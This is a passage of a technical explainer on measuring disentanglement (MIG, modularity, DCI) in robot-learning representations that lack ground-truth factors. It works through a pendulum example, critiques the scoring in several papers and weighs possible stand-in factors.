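# Evaluating disentanglement and interpretability in robot learning without ground-truth factors

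## What disentanglement scores measure, and why robot policies lack the labels

A neural network turns its input into successive lists of numbers as it computes an output. Each list is a representation of the input, and each position in it belongs to one unit of the network. A representation is usually called disentangled when each unit tracks one separate thing that varies in the data. In a network that processes pictures, for example, one unit might track an object's size and another its position. *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations* (Eastwood and Williams, 2018) described visual inspection as the standard way to judge disentanglement. Numerical scores have become common since, and most of them compare the units with a list of the factors that produced the data.

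Disentanglement scores compare a model's units with a list of ground-truth factors, which robot learning lacks. *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2023) is the fullest attempt to work around this, using decision trees to build substitutes for the missing factors.

### A pendulum and a small network

The simplest robot that Wang and colleagues studied is a simulated rod on a motorised hinge. The task is to swing the rod upright and hold it there using little effort. The motor is too weak to lift the rod in one go, so a successful controller has to swing it back and forth first.

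The joint angle θ, which is zero when the rod stands upright, and the angular velocity θ̇ completely describe the physical situation and together are called the state. The controller observes the state as three numbers, cos θ, sin θ and θ̇. A policy is a function from observations to actions, and here the action is a single number, the torque at the hinge. One policy that Wang and colleagues trained is a network with three inputs, hidden layers of ten and four units, and one output. They read the four units in the second hidden layer. A unit's neuron response is the number it produces at one time step.

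A rollout is a recorded run of the policy, with the state, observation, action and neuron responses at every step. For the pendulum, the team collected 100 rollouts of at most 100 steps each, for up to 10,000 time steps and 40,000 neuron responses.

In the pendulum task, state and observation differ only slightly, since either can be worked out from the other. The difference matters more in the same team's driving task, where the policy receives a camera image and the state includes the car's distance from the centre of its lane. Echchahed and Castro (2025) write in *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent typically gets a partial and possibly noisy summary of the state.

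### Counting information in bits

A factor of variation is one of the separate quantities whose changes account for the differences in the data. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2020) describes the underlying assumption that a natural process or a computer program first draws values for the factors, such as the content and position of objects, and then produces an observation from them. A factor is a ground-truth factor if the evaluator has its value for every sample.

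Entropy measures how uncertain a variable is. For a factor $v$ with a finite set of values it is

$$H(v) = -\sum_{x} p(x)\log_2 p(x),$$

in bits. If the rod is to the left of upright half the time and to the right half the time, its side has an entropy of 1 bit. Four equally likely positions would give 2 bits, and a quantity that never changes gives none.

Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which disappears when one learns something else:

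$$I(z;v) = H(v) - H(v \mid z).$$

Here $z$ is a unit's response and $H(v \mid z)$ is the uncertainty about the factor that remains after seeing that response. Mutual information is never negative, and it is zero only if the two variables are independent, as *How to Not Measure Disentanglement* (2019) notes. For a factor with discrete values, it cannot exceed $H(v)$. It does not depend on the relation having a particular shape, so a unit whose response rises and falls twice each time the rod turns full circle can still carry plenty of information about the angle.

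Neuron responses are continuous, so evaluators usually sort them into bins and count. Locatello and colleagues used 10,000 points and 20 bins per unit. The number of bins affects the estimate, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

### The mutual information gap

The mutual information gap, or MIG, comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Isolating Sources of Disentanglement in VAEs*. For each factor one finds the unit that carries the most information about it, subtracts the information carried by the runner-up, and divides by the factor's entropy. The score is the average over all $K$ factors:

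$$\mathrm{MIG} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{1}{H(v_k)}\Big(I(z_{j(k)};v_k) - \max_{j\neq j(k)} I(z_j;v_k)\Big),$$

where $j(k)$ is the most informative unit for factor $k$. It runs from 0 to 1.

Suppose someone has labelled every time step of the pendulum with the side the rod is on, and both sides are equally frequent, so the factor's entropy is 1 bit. Unit A is high on 90% of the right-hand steps and low on 90% of the left-hand ones. For unit B, both figures are 70%. Given A's response, the remaining uncertainty about the side is that of a coin with a 90:10 bias, or 0.469 bits, so A carries 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits of information about the side. B carries 1 − 0.881 = 0.119 bits. The gap is 0.412 bits, and dividing it by the entropy of 1 bit gives a MIG of 0.41.

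If B were an exact copy of A, the MIG would drop to zero, although the network would have lost nothing useful. If B had no relation to the side, the MIG would be 0.53, well short of 1, because A is unreliable. A middling MIG can therefore occur because B is almost as informative about the side as A, or because A is not very informative, and the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

Dividing by entropy makes scores comparable across factors that carry different amounts of information. In dSprites, a standard set of drawings of simple shapes, scale takes 6 values and rotation takes 40. If all values are equally likely, a unit can carry at most about 2.6 bits about scale and 5.3 about rotation, so without the division rotation would count roughly double. Chen and colleagues considered averaging the best unit's information without the subtraction, but that average can stay fairly high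 when every unit mixes several factors or when several units repeat the same one. They included the subtraction because they wanted a score that falls in both cases.

### Modularity and the DCI scores

MIG starts from a factor and looks across the units. Ridgeway and Mozer (2018), in *Learning Deep Disentangled Embeddings With the F-Statistic Loss*, proposed a modularity score that starts from a unit and looks across the factors. Let $m_{if}$ be the mutual information between unit $i$ and factor $f$, let $f^*$ be the factor about which the unit carries most, and let $N$ be the number of factors. Then

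$$\mathrm{modularity}_i = 1 - \frac{\sum_{f\neq f^*} m_{if}^2}{m_{if^*}^2\,(N-1)},$$

and the score for the whole representation is the average over units. A unit that carries information about a single factor scores 1, and one that carries the same amount about every factor scores 0.

Squaring shrinks the penalty for a unit that carries information about more than one factor. With two factors, a unit that carries 0.6 bits about one and 0.3 about the other scores 1 − 0.09/0.36 = 0.75. Dividing by $N-1$ shrinks the penalty further as the number of factors grows. A unit split evenly between two factors scores 0 if there are no others, but 0.89 if there are eight more about which it carries no information. A high modularity score is therefore weaker evidence when there are many factors.

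Eastwood and Williams based their framework, DCI (disentanglement, completeness and informativeness), on prediction. One trains a model to predict each factor from all the units, then measures how much each unit contributed to each prediction, for instance from the weights of a linear regression or the importance values of a random forest (a large collection of decision trees). This gives a table with a row for every unit and a column for every factor. A unit's disentanglement is high when its importance is concentrated on one factor, and the overall disentanglement score gives more weight to units that matter more. A factor's completeness is high when the importance for predicting it is concentrated in one unit. Both scores measure concentration as one minus an entropy, scaled so that an even spread gives zero. Informativeness is based on the prediction error, with a smaller error meaning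 that the representation contains more of the factor.

The terminology is inconsistent across papers. Ridgeway and Mozer use "modularity" for what DCI calls disentanglement and "compactness" for what it calls completeness. "Disentanglement" can also refer to all three DCI criteria together, as *Evaluating Disentanglement of Structured Representations* (2021) notes, so "modularity" and "compactness" are clearer names for the separate properties. Informativeness differs slightly from Ridgeway and Mozer's explicitness, which means that a simple mapping, such as a linear one, recovers the factor. *DCI-ES* (2022) points out that a weak predictor may miss information that is present, and proposes measuring explicitness separately.

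### One property without the others

Let $a$ be the side the rod is on and $b$ the direction it is turning. Each is coded as 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two are independent. Five small representations of the pair separate the properties. The formulas above give their scores.

| Units | One factor per unit? | One unit per factor? | Both factors recoverable? | MIG | Modularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
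| $a$, $b$ | yes | yes | yes | 1 | 1 |
| $a$, $a$, $b$, $b$ | yes | no | yes | 0 | 1 |
| $2a+b$, and a constant | no | yes | yes | 1 | 0 for the live unit |
| $a+b$, $a-b$ | no | no | yes | 0 | 0 |
| $a$ and $b$, each wrong 30% of the time | yes | yes | poorly | 0.12 | 1 |

The third row shows how MIG can mislead when reported alone. A single unit encodes every factor, and the score is perfect because no other unit competes with it. This happens in practice. In *FAVAE* (2019), which tested representations of sequences on a simple two-dimensional reaching task, MIG could become large when one unit encoded both the goal position and the shape of the path, and the experiments excluded such cases. The last row shows a similar problem with modularity. The formula divides by the unit's own best value, so the score doesn't measure how much information the unit holds.

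In *Measuring Disentanglement*, Carbonneau, Zaïdi and colleagues (2022) tested a case like the second row, with four factors each copied into two units, and another with two factors each copied into four units. MIG was 0.0 in both cases, while DCI completeness, computed with random forests, fell from 0.7 to 0.4 with the extra copies. When they encoded four angles, each as a cosine and a sine, modularity stayed at 1.0 and MIG was again 0.0.

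That last result applies to the pendulum, whose observation contains the same cosine and sine. Ridgeway and Mozer use this pair as their example of a good representation that is not compact, because it avoids the jump that a single number for the angle makes where a full turn begins again. A policy that kept the pair in two units would be representing the angle sensibly, but could get a MIG near zero for it. The score also depends on which states occur in the rollouts. Carbonneau and colleagues drew angles evenly from the whole circle, whereas a good policy keeps the rod close to upright most of the time. Near upright, the cosine hardly changes and the sine carries nearly all the information about the angle, so the same two units would probably get a higher MIG.

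Carbonneau and colleagues conclude that modularity matters more in practice than compactness, and that evaluators should report the properties separately. There is a good case for both recommendations in robotics, where many quantities of interest are angles. The choice of score also matters, since different scores can rank the same models differently.

### Where the labels come from, and why behaviours have none

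All these formulas require known factors. Synthetic image benchmarks can supply them because the settings used to generate each image serve as its labels. The dSprites program looped over 3 shapes, 6 scales, 40 rotations and a 32 by 32 grid of positions, producing 737,280 labelled images. A set of synthetic faces used by Chen and colleagues has 21 values of azimuth, 11 of elevation and 11 of lighting. MPI3D, one of the sets in the study by Locatello and colleagues, contains real images of a robotic arm, but its labels also describe how the scene was arranged, not what a controller was trying to achieve. *Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (2026) still relies on known factors, since it reports MIG separately for each hidden variable of an abstract dataset. Locatello and colleagues proved that the factors cannot be recovered from unlabelled data without assumptions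 about both the model and the data.

Nobody sets a policy's behaviours in this way. The pendulum's training procedure rewards keeping the rod upright and using little motor effort. It doesn't specify behaviours such as "push clockwise while the rod hangs to the lower left" or "brake just before the top". If the trained network does these things, they emerged during training, and the evaluator learns of them afterwards, if at all.

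One could watch the rollouts and label the behaviours by hand, but the labels would be correlated, and the scores assume that factors are independent. Wang and colleagues give the example of a robot that moves forward at high or low speed, where a unit that responds to one speed also carries information about the other. Suppose two behaviours, each either on or off and each on half the time, agree on 90% of time steps. A unit that copies the first behaviour carries 1 bit about it and, because of the correlation, 0.531 bits about the second. Its modularity is 1 − 0.531², or 0.72, even though the unit is not entangled. Image benchmarks avoid this problem by combining every value of one factor with every value of the others. This isn't possible with a policy, because its actions determine which states occur together.

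There is also no single right level of detail for describing behavior. One can describe the same half-second of the pendulum's motion as a torque of a certain size, a push to the left, a stage in building up swing, or part of getting upright. Wang and colleagues describe a continuum from the detailed state at every instant to high-level strategies, and they look for a level that is concise enough for a person but still captures how the policy acts locally. That goal is reasonable, but the evaluator chooses the level, and a unit may look pure at one level and mixed at another.

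It is tempting to reply that a simulator does store ground truth, namely θ and θ̇ at every step. Those values are exact, and Echchahed and Castro list several ways of evaluating representations that rely on true states. The difficulty is that the state variables need not be the quantities on which the policy's actions depend. Consider the rod's energy, which up to a constant factor is

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\dot\theta^2 + c\cos\theta,$$

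where $c$ depends on gravity and the rod's length. Engineers who design swing-up controllers by hand often work with this quantity, because it shows whether the rod has enough swing to reach the top. Suppose a trained unit tracked it. Scored against θ and θ̇, the unit would look entangled, since it carries information about both. Scored against $E$, it would look perfect. The unit is hypothetical, but no amount of precision in the simulator's records would settle which of the two verdicts to report. Wang and colleagues acknowledge a version of this limit in their own method: people choose the state variables in advance, and those may not be expressive enough to capture what the policy has learned.

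### Disentanglement and interpretability

Disentanglement is a statistical relation between units and variables that a computer can calculate without a person. Interpretability is whether a person who sees a unit's response, or an explanation derived from it, can understand what the policy is doing or predict what it will do next. Echchahed and Castro treat the two separately in their survey. For disentanglement, they describe testing whether a simple classifier can tell which factor was held fixed. For interpretability, they describe altering parts of the input and observing how the policy's output changes, to find out what its decisions depend on.

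Disentanglement and interpretability can each occur without the other. A unit might track θ̇ cleanly but have almost no influence on the torque, so its excellent score would explain very little of the behaviour. Another unit might follow one factor exactly, but that factor could be a combination of seventeen joint positions and velocities that no engineer has a name for. Conversely, the pair $a+b$ and $a-b$ in the table scores zero on both measures, yet anyone who has the two formulas can recover the side and the direction by adding and subtracting.

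The link between disentanglement and interpretability is a hypothesis. Chen and colleagues reported in 2018 that people generally consider disentangled variables to contain interpretable information. For robots, Wang and colleagues posit that each neuron should learn an abstraction tied to one strategy for part of the task. In a walking robot, one neuron might follow the phases of the gait and another might account for recovery from a slip. They also hypothesise, more strongly, that having one type of strategy within a single neuron is necessary for better interpretability.

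The weaker form of the hypothesis is plausible. Recognising a behaviour is harder when a person has to watch four units at once instead of one, and the difference presumably grows with the size of the network. The claim that disentanglement is necessary is harder to defend, because a short formula can sometimes undo a mixture. Some caution about the benefits is also warranted because, across more than 14,000 models trained on images, Locatello and colleagues could not confirm the common assumption that disentanglement helps with later tasks, such as by letting a classifier learn from fewer examples. That benefit is different from human understanding, so the result doesn't refute the hypothesis about robots. Testing the hypothesis requires a disentanglement score and a separate measurement of what people can understand or predict, and nobody can compute the score until someone has decided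 what to use as factors.

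## Choosing what stands in for the missing factors

An evaluator scoring the pendulum policy could use several things in place of labels. The simulator logs the angle, the angular velocity and the torque at every step. With more work, the evaluator could measure how quickly each rollout gets the rod upright, or fit a decision tree to the policy and use its rules. The formulas for modularity and MIG accept any of these, but what the score means depends on which one is used.

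| Stand-in | What the evaluator needs | What it assumes | What a high score would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables from a simulator or sensors | Logged values aligned with the neuron responses | The policy relies on the variables that engineers chose to log | Units track separate physical quantities |
| Components of the action | Logged commands or measured motion | The control axes are sensible units of behaviour | Units go with separate axes of movement |
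| Named skills | A performance measure for each skill, and cases that differ in skill | The experts' list is right and the measures capture it | Parts of the representation go with separate abilities |
| Separately controllable variables | Transitions under many actions, including doing nothing | Each action changes few variables at once | Units track things the robot can change one at a time |
| Movement attributes | A formula for each attribute, such as step height | The attributes vary separately in the rollouts | Units follow movements that people have names for |
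| Automaton states | A policy with memory, and a way to extract the automaton | The policy works in a small number of modes | Units mark separate modes |
| Learned rules | A readable model, such as a tree, fitted to the policy | The rules reproduce the policy closely | Units go with separate rules about the state |

An evaluator can fix the state variables, action components, skills and movement attributes before looking inside the policy. Automaton states and rules are extracted from the policy itself, so they are more likely to match what it does. But the extraction can also produce the match, because these factors may be computed from the same units that the evaluator wants to score.

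### State variables and probes

State variables are the obvious default substitute for the missing factors, and evaluators usually look for them with probes. A probe is a small model trained to predict a known variable from neuron responses while the policy stays frozen. A probe that reads all the neurons at once shows only that the information is somewhere in the network. Evaluators need a separate probe for each neuron to see how the network distributes that information.

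Rodriguez-Sanchez, Allen and Konidaris (2025), in *From Pixels to Factors*, used probes of the second kind to check representations learned from the pixels of small grid worlds. For every pair of a learned variable and a true state variable, they trained a neural network to predict the true variable from the learned one and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variance that the prediction explains. They matched learned variables to true ones to make the $R^2$ values of the matched pairs as high as possible. They reported the average $R^2$ of the matched pairs and the average of the highest $R^2$ that each learned variable reached for any other state variable. A perfect representation of independent variables would score 1 on the first average and 0 on the second.

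Both numbers are necessary because the unwanted $R^2$ can fall when a representation loses information, as well as when separation improves. In one world, where an agent has to fetch a key and open a door, removing one part of the training objective lowered the unwanted $R^2$ from 0.25 to 0.10, but it also lowered the matched $R^2$ from 0.57 to 0.20, so the representation had lost most of its information.

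The correlations that a policy creates between state variables also affect probes. If the pendulum always swings through the bottom at about the same speed, a probe can partly predict the speed from a unit that tracks only the angle. If the network has no memory, the evaluator can avoid this problem by feeding in observations computed from every combination of angle and velocity on a grid instead of using rollouts, much as the image benchmarks do. The result describes what the units compute in general, including in states that the policy never visits, so it is best to report it alongside the rollout figures.

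Memory makes a low score harder to interpret. Echchahed and Castro note that recurrent networks make up for incomplete observations by carrying information forward in a hidden state. A unit in such a network could track how long ago a foot touched the ground. That quantity is useful and quite possibly simple, but it would look like noise when compared with current joint positions.

### Components of the action

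Commands are often easier to obtain than the full state. *GDLAM* (Yang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) used them to score latent action models, which learn from videos without recorded robot commands. An encoder compares two frames and produces a code for what changed, called the latent action, and a decoder predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code. Developers then use the codes to pretrain robot policies, so the scores describe an input to policy training, not the policy's own neurons.

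The Group-Disentangled Latent Action Model (GDLAM) splits its code into four groups of 32 numbers, one meant for static appearance and three for change. Its training objective includes penalties that push the groups towards different directions, keep each group inactive when it has nothing to encode, limit its effect to a small part of the image, and separate the static group from the other three.

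Yang and colleagues used the robot's relative action as the factors. It has seven components, six for the motion of the end effector (the hand or tool at the end of the arm) and one for the gripper. Codes from different models cover different numbers of time steps, so they summed the six motion components over the steps each code covers and kept the gripper's final state. This gives every target the same format, but a target summed over many steps is still a different quantity from one that covers a single step. They drew 5,000 transitions from the robot manipulation dataset Bridge V2, none of which were in any model's training data, and sorted each continuous variable into 20 bins with equal numbers of samples. For DCI, they reported only the disentanglement part, computed with boosted decision trees.

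| Model | Modularity | MIG | DCI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moto | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| UniVLA | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.51 |
| LAPA | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.55 |
| DreamDojo | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| MVP-LAM | 0.58 | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| GDLAM | 0.86 | 0.68 | 0.88 |

Yang and colleagues call these scores label-free because the model receives no factor labels during training and they use the recorded actions only afterwards, for evaluation. That is a fair description of the training, but the scores require seven measured numbers for every transition, so they can't be computed on the action-free videos that motivate the method. In a stricter sense, a score is label-free only if it can be computed from the representations alone. By that standard, these are ordinary supervised scores that use the action in place of factor labels.

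A larger problem with the comparison between models is that Yang and colleagues grouped the units differently when they measured modularity. They pooled the mutual information within each group before applying the formula, using four groups for GDLAM but treating the whole code of every other model as one. A code of seven units that each track a different component perfectly and carry equal amounts of information would have a modularity of 1 if scored unit by unit. Scored as a single group, it would get 0, because the group is equally informative about all seven components. The other models' scores of 0.45 to 0.58 therefore measure how unevenly each whole code carries information about the seven components, and don't show whether individual units respond to more than one.

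The four groups also limit GDLAM's own score. If every group holds at least one component, and each component's information is equal in amount and sits entirely in one group, the average modularity is 0.875 however the seven components are divided. GDLAM scores just below that, at 0.86. Unequal amounts would allow a higher value, so 0.875 isn't a strict ceiling, but the comparison suggests that GDLAM's score reflects the ratio of groups to factors as well as the quality of the code.

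GDLAM's MIG of 0.68 is hard to reconcile with another estimate in the same paper, which puts the information its whole code carries about the whole action at 1.22 bits. No single unit can carry more than that about one component. But a variable in 20 equally filled bins has an entropy of log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. Even if the gripper contributed a perfect 1 to the average, a MIG of 0.68 would require the best unit to carry an average of about 2.7 bits more than the second-best unit on the other six components. Yang and colleagues present the 1.22-bit estimate as a lower bound and rely on the ranking of models instead of the absolute amounts, so the true value may be much higher. They may also have computed the entropy with different bins. In either case, per-component values would be more informative than the average.

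Two of their other tests fit the name "label-free" better because neither uses recorded actions. In the first, they disturbed one group at a time and measured how much the predicted features changed in the image region belonging to each group. The average spillover into other groups' regions was 0.05, compared with 0.24 to 0.35 for the other models. In the second, they tried to predict each group from the rest and got an $R^2$ of 0.14, compared with 0.47 to 0.58. The other models have no groups, so the team split their codes in half for both tests and, for the first, matched each half to a fixed half of the image. Nothing in those models' training would have made arbitrary halves independent, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge this by offering the comparison for reference only.

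A fairer comparison is between GDLAM with one group, which scored 0.48 on DCI, and GDLAM with more groups, which scored 0.69 with two, 0.88 with four and 0.85 with eight. This supports the claim that grouping matters, although the single-group version also carried less information about the action (0.94 bits against 1.24). It is less clear which training penalty raises DCI. In the main ablation, DCI fell to 0.64 without the penalty that separates static appearance from change, but the appendix gives 0.83 for what appears to be the same experiment.

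GDLAM's code was also more useful for pretraining. On SIMPLER, a simulated manipulation benchmark, policies pretrained with it succeeded 66.7% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the next-best code. On a physical robot with a separate policy for each task, the success rates were 53.1% and 48.8%, a difference of about 7 successes in 160 trials. These gains can't be attributed to disentanglement alone, because GDLAM's code is also more informative.

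Action components have some general weaknesses as factors. Their axes are a convention. If two of the components are forward and sideways motion, rotating the coordinate frame by 45 degrees means that a unit that tracked only forward motion now carries similar amounts of information about both new axes. The pendulum has only one action component, which leaves modularity undefined because the formula divides by the number of factors minus one. In a policy's last hidden layer, the action is a direct function of the units, so some association between the units and the action is guaranteed.

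### Named skills with performance measures

A coach would describe a racing driver in different terms, such as vehicle handling or gaze control. *Disentangled Skill Representations for Predictive Human Modeling* (Schrum, Gopinath and colleagues, August 2026) builds a representation around such terms. Its method, SAIL, models people rather than robots, but its measures could carry over. SAIL represents each participant as one vector, with a slice for each subskill. In a driving simulator, 95 participants drove 1,545 laps, and expert coaches helped define measures for six subskills. For example, peak sideways force in a cornering drill stood for vehicle handling, and a written test stood for know-how.

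SAIL's training includes counterfactual swaps. Each swap replaces the slice of a driver's vector assigned to one subskill with the same slice from another driver. The model generates driving from the combined vector and is penalised unless the measure for that subskill matches the second driver's. No recording exists of this hybrid driver, so this step doesn't compare the generated driving with real laps.

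Schrum and colleagues describe three measures of disentanglement in words. One way to make them precise, for $K$ subskills, starts with $p_{k\ell}$, the accuracy with which slice $k$ predicts the measures of subskill $\ell$. The alignment ratio compares a slice's accuracy on its own subskill with its accuracy on the others:

$$\mathrm{AR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{p_{kk}}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\ell\neq k}p_{k\ell}}.$$

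The targeted change index uses the swaps. If $d_{kj}$ is the size of the change in feature $j$ of the trajectory after a swap of slice $k$, and $T_k$ is the set of features that subskill $k$ should affect, then

$$\mathrm{TCI} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{\sum_{j\in T_k}d_{kj}}{\sum_{j}d_{kj}}.$$

The relative influence ratio keeps the feature fixed and compares slices. With $e_{\ell k}$ for the change in the feature expected to reflect subskill $k$ when one perturbs slice $\ell$,

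$$\mathrm{RIR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{e_{kk}}{\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{\ell\neq k}e_{\ell k}}.$$

These formulas don't specify how to measure accuracy or the size of a change, and Schrum and colleagues may have normalised differently, so values from another implementation would not be comparable with theirs. They trained a version without the swaps to find out how much the swaps contribute. Standard errors are in brackets.

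| Measure | Racing, full SAIL | Racing, no swaps | Baseball, full SAIL | Baseball, no swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment ratio | 3.25 (0.79) | 1.24 (0.08) | 0.76 (0.03) | 0.42 (0.02) |
| Targeted change index | 0.93 (0.06) | 0.89 (0.10) | 0.146 (0.019) | 0.139 (0.013) |
| Relative influence ratio | 2.11 (0.46) | 1.76 (0.19) | 1.24 (0.05) | 1.13 (0.18) |

Schrum and colleagues conclude that removing the swaps substantially reduces all three measures. The table supports this for the alignment ratio, but the drops in the other two are no bigger than the standard errors. The evidence that swaps make the slices selectively controllable, as they were designed to do, is therefore weak. The paper's combined interpretability score, which falls from 3.0 to 1.37 in racing, makes the effect look more uniform than it is. The score rescales each measure so that the worst of seven methods gets 0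 and the best gets 1. As a result, a difference in the relative influence ratio that is within the margin of error accounts for well over a third of the score's total drop.

The supplementary baseball data consist of 74 recorded swings from 13 players, plus synthetic participants. All the alignment ratios for these data are below 1, which under the formula above would mean that slices predicted other subskills better than their own. The targeted change index ranged only from 0.128 to 0.146 across methods, so it has little power to distinguish them in this domain.

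Schrum and colleagues used the same performance measures to supervise training and as targets in the evaluation, so the alignment ratio partly tests whether the supervision worked. They also compared SAIL with a coach's independent ratings of 22 drivers held out from training and found a rank correlation of 0.81. This is good evidence for the overall skill estimate, but it doesn't validate the slices because the comparison did not cover individual subskills.

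Named skills are hard to use with a single robot policy, mainly because a skill describes a driver as a whole. A single trained policy has one level of skill at braking, so there is no variation to score. Named skills are better suited to comparing many policies, or versions of one policy saved during training. The evaluator would also need a shared model that assigns each policy a vector, as SAIL does for people, because unit 3 of one network has no particular relation to unit 3 of another.

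### Factors defined by what actions change or reveal

Another approach is to let the robot's own actions determine the factors. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues define a factor as a state variable that the agent can influence separately from the rest. Their method compares what happens after an action $a$ with what happens after a special action $a_0$, which is to do nothing. Let $T(s'\mid s,a)$ be the probability of reaching state $s'$ from state $s$. If the action affects only variable $j$, all the other variables follow their natural course in both cases and cancel:

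$$\log\frac{T(s'\mid s,a)}{T(s'\mid s,a_0)} = \log\frac{T(s'_j\mid s,a)}{T(s'_j\mid s,a_0)}.$$

The ratio depends on only one variable, so learning it from data gives a signal about that variable. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues prove that the factors can be recovered, up to their order and an invertible rescaling of each one, under several conditions. The observation must determine the state, every factor must respond to some action in a way that differs enough from its natural behaviour, and the learned solution must be sparse, meaning that each action's effect, compared with doing nothing, appears in at most one learned variable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that their training objective leads to sparse solutions.

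They tested the method with the probe matrices described above in three grid worlds: a taxi that carries passengers, a set of four rooms, and a world with a key and a door. It did better than the other methods they tested, but its matched $R^2$ of 0.57 in the door world is far from full recovery. Part of the shortfall probably comes from the door's position, which stays fixed within an episode, so the agent cannot control it and nothing in the method favors isolating it. Removing the comparison with doing nothing lowered the matched $R^2$ only to 0.51, with standard deviations of 0.04 and 0.08 over five runs. This ablation therefore doesn't show much of an effect from the comparison, which is the method's central idea, though it may matter more in other worlds.

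The door also matters for interpretability, because an agent has to perceive where the door is to open it, and a person who wants to understand the policy would want to know which units carry that information. Scoring only controllable factors would leave those units out or count them as impure. Another limitation is that the controllable factors depend on the available actions. An agent that moves up, down, left and right needs two factors, whereas one that turns and steps needs a third for its orientation.

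The pendulum fits this scheme badly. Zero torque is a natural way of doing nothing, but the only action changes the velocity, which then changes the angle, so no action moves the angle separately. Rodriguez-Sanchez and colleagues acknowledge that some relevant variables can't be controlled in one step, or at all. In robotics that probably includes most positions, since motors act on them through forces.

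*Disentanglement by means of action-induced representations* (February 2026) treats actions as experiments that reveal factors without changing them. The factors are fixed properties of a physical system, such as an object's mass $m$ and charge $q$, and each experiment's outcome depends on some of them. The representation is a list of numbers, and the model may use only a subset of the list to predict each experiment's outcome. A minimal representation has no spare entries, and each outcome determines every entry used to predict it. The main theorem guarantees that a minimal representation separates factors that several experiments share. Suppose one experiment measures an object's weight and another measures the electric force on it. If the data also include both experiments done together, mass and charge each occur in two of the three datasets, and every minimal representation separates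 them. With only the weight experiment and the combined one, mass is still separate, but an entry for $m+q$ is as acceptable as one for $q$.

The check used simulated data with four known factors, one of which two experiments shared. Over 20 training runs, the shared factor had a MIG close to 1, and the others scored much lower, as the theory allows. A second simulation, more instructive for robotics, used two actions. One was a collision, whose outcome depends on the mass $m$, and the other switched on an electric field, which accelerates an object with charge $q$ in proportion to $q/m$. The network's two units learned $m$ and $q/m$. A physicist who had listed mass and charge as the factors would have called the second unit entangled, although it holds exactly the quantity that the experiment can reveal. When the simulation added a strong magnetic field that no action controlled, both units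 became mixtures.

For a robot, factors of this kind could be the weight of a load or the friction of a floor. They are suited to testing whether a policy has inferred the properties of its surroundings. The evaluator has to vary those properties between rollouts and include movements that they affect differently.

### Movement attributes and automaton states

Movement attributes can also stand in for the missing factors. They are quantities that an evaluator computes from the recorded motion, such as forward speed, turning rate or step height. The evaluator can then compare every unit with every attribute and label each unit with the attribute it follows most closely. These labels are readable from the outset, unlike many state variables. But the best match can be close to arbitrary when attributes vary together. When a robot walks with a steady gait, for example, its hip angle, knee angle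 and step height all repeat with the same period, so a unit that tracks the phase of the gait will be informative about all of them. The evaluator needs rollouts at several speeds, with turns and disturbances, to make the attributes vary separately. Good matches can also arise by chance. With 200 units and 30 attributes, there are 6,000 pairs to compare, and some will match well for this reason alone.

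An automaton better describes a policy that works in distinct modes, such as reaching, grasping and lifting. It consists of a finite set of states, an action or style of action for each, and rules for moving between them. To extract one from a recurrent policy, an evaluator can record the hidden state at each step, group similar hidden states into a limited number of classes, note which class follows which under each kind of observation, and merge the classes that behave alike. The automaton's state at each time step then serves as the factor and, unlike a list of current state variables, can capture memory.

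The classes come from the hidden units, so those units are bound to be informative about them, and only the distribution of that information among units is a real finding. Testing whether the automaton describes the policy requires letting it choose the actions in place of the network and comparing the results. The score also depends on how the states are coded. If the automaton's state is a single factor with several values, modularity is undefined, as it was for the torque. If each state becomes its own yes-or-no factor, the factors exclude one another, so a unit that marks one state perfectly is also informative about the others. Such a unit scores 0.98 with four equally common states but 0 with two, because each factor is then the negation of the other.

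### Matching the stand-in to the question

The choice is easier once the evaluator has written down the sentence that a high score is supposed to support.

- "This unit tracks the joint angle" calls for state variables. If the network has no memory, a grid of artificial observations belongs next to the rollouts.
- "This unit goes with the gripper" calls for action components. To claim that the unit drives the gripper, one also has to change its response and watch what happens.
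- "Braking can improve without any change in swinging up" calls for named skills, measured over many policies.
- "The network separates the things the robot can change" calls for controllable variables, provided there is a sensible way to do nothing. If the sentence is about the weight of a load, action-induced factors fit better.
- "This unit follows forward speed" calls for movement attributes, from rollouts in which speed and gait phase vary separately.
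- "This unit means the robot is recovering from a slip" calls for an automaton if the policy depends on memory, and otherwise for rules such as decision paths, which have the advantage of stating the conditions.

If an evaluation needs to support two claims, computing a separate score for each is better than pooling their factors. A list that contains both the joint angle and the torque that depends on it makes every unit appear to encode more than one factor.

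Before scoring, the evaluator should drop any candidate factor that hardly varies in the rollouts, because its entropy is too small to divide by. When one factor is nearly a function of another, the evaluator should remove one of them, collect rollouts in which they vary separately, or use a score that corrects for the dependence, such as the one with Wang and colleagues' calibration term.

All of these decisions can move a score by more than the differences that papers report, so the evaluator should record them before computing anything:

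- the formula, units and sampling rate of every factor, and whether a neuron response at one time step goes with the state at that step or the next;
- what counts as a unit, with the same rule for every model in the comparison;
- the number of rollouts, their starting states, and any that the evaluator excluded;
- the entropy of each factor and the mutual information between each pair of factors;
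- the number and type of bins, or the model that makes the predictions;
- for automata and rules, how often the extracted model chooses the same action as the policy on rollouts that played no part in the extraction;
- which other stand-ins the evaluator tried, and why they were rejected.

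## Building pseudo-factors from decision trees

Wang and colleagues extract rules by fitting a decision tree to each neuron that describes how its response depends on the state. Every path through every tree becomes a pseudo-factor, a constructed variable that stands in for a missing ground-truth factor. Because the rules are learned, nobody has to list the robot's behaviours in advance.

### From rollouts to rules

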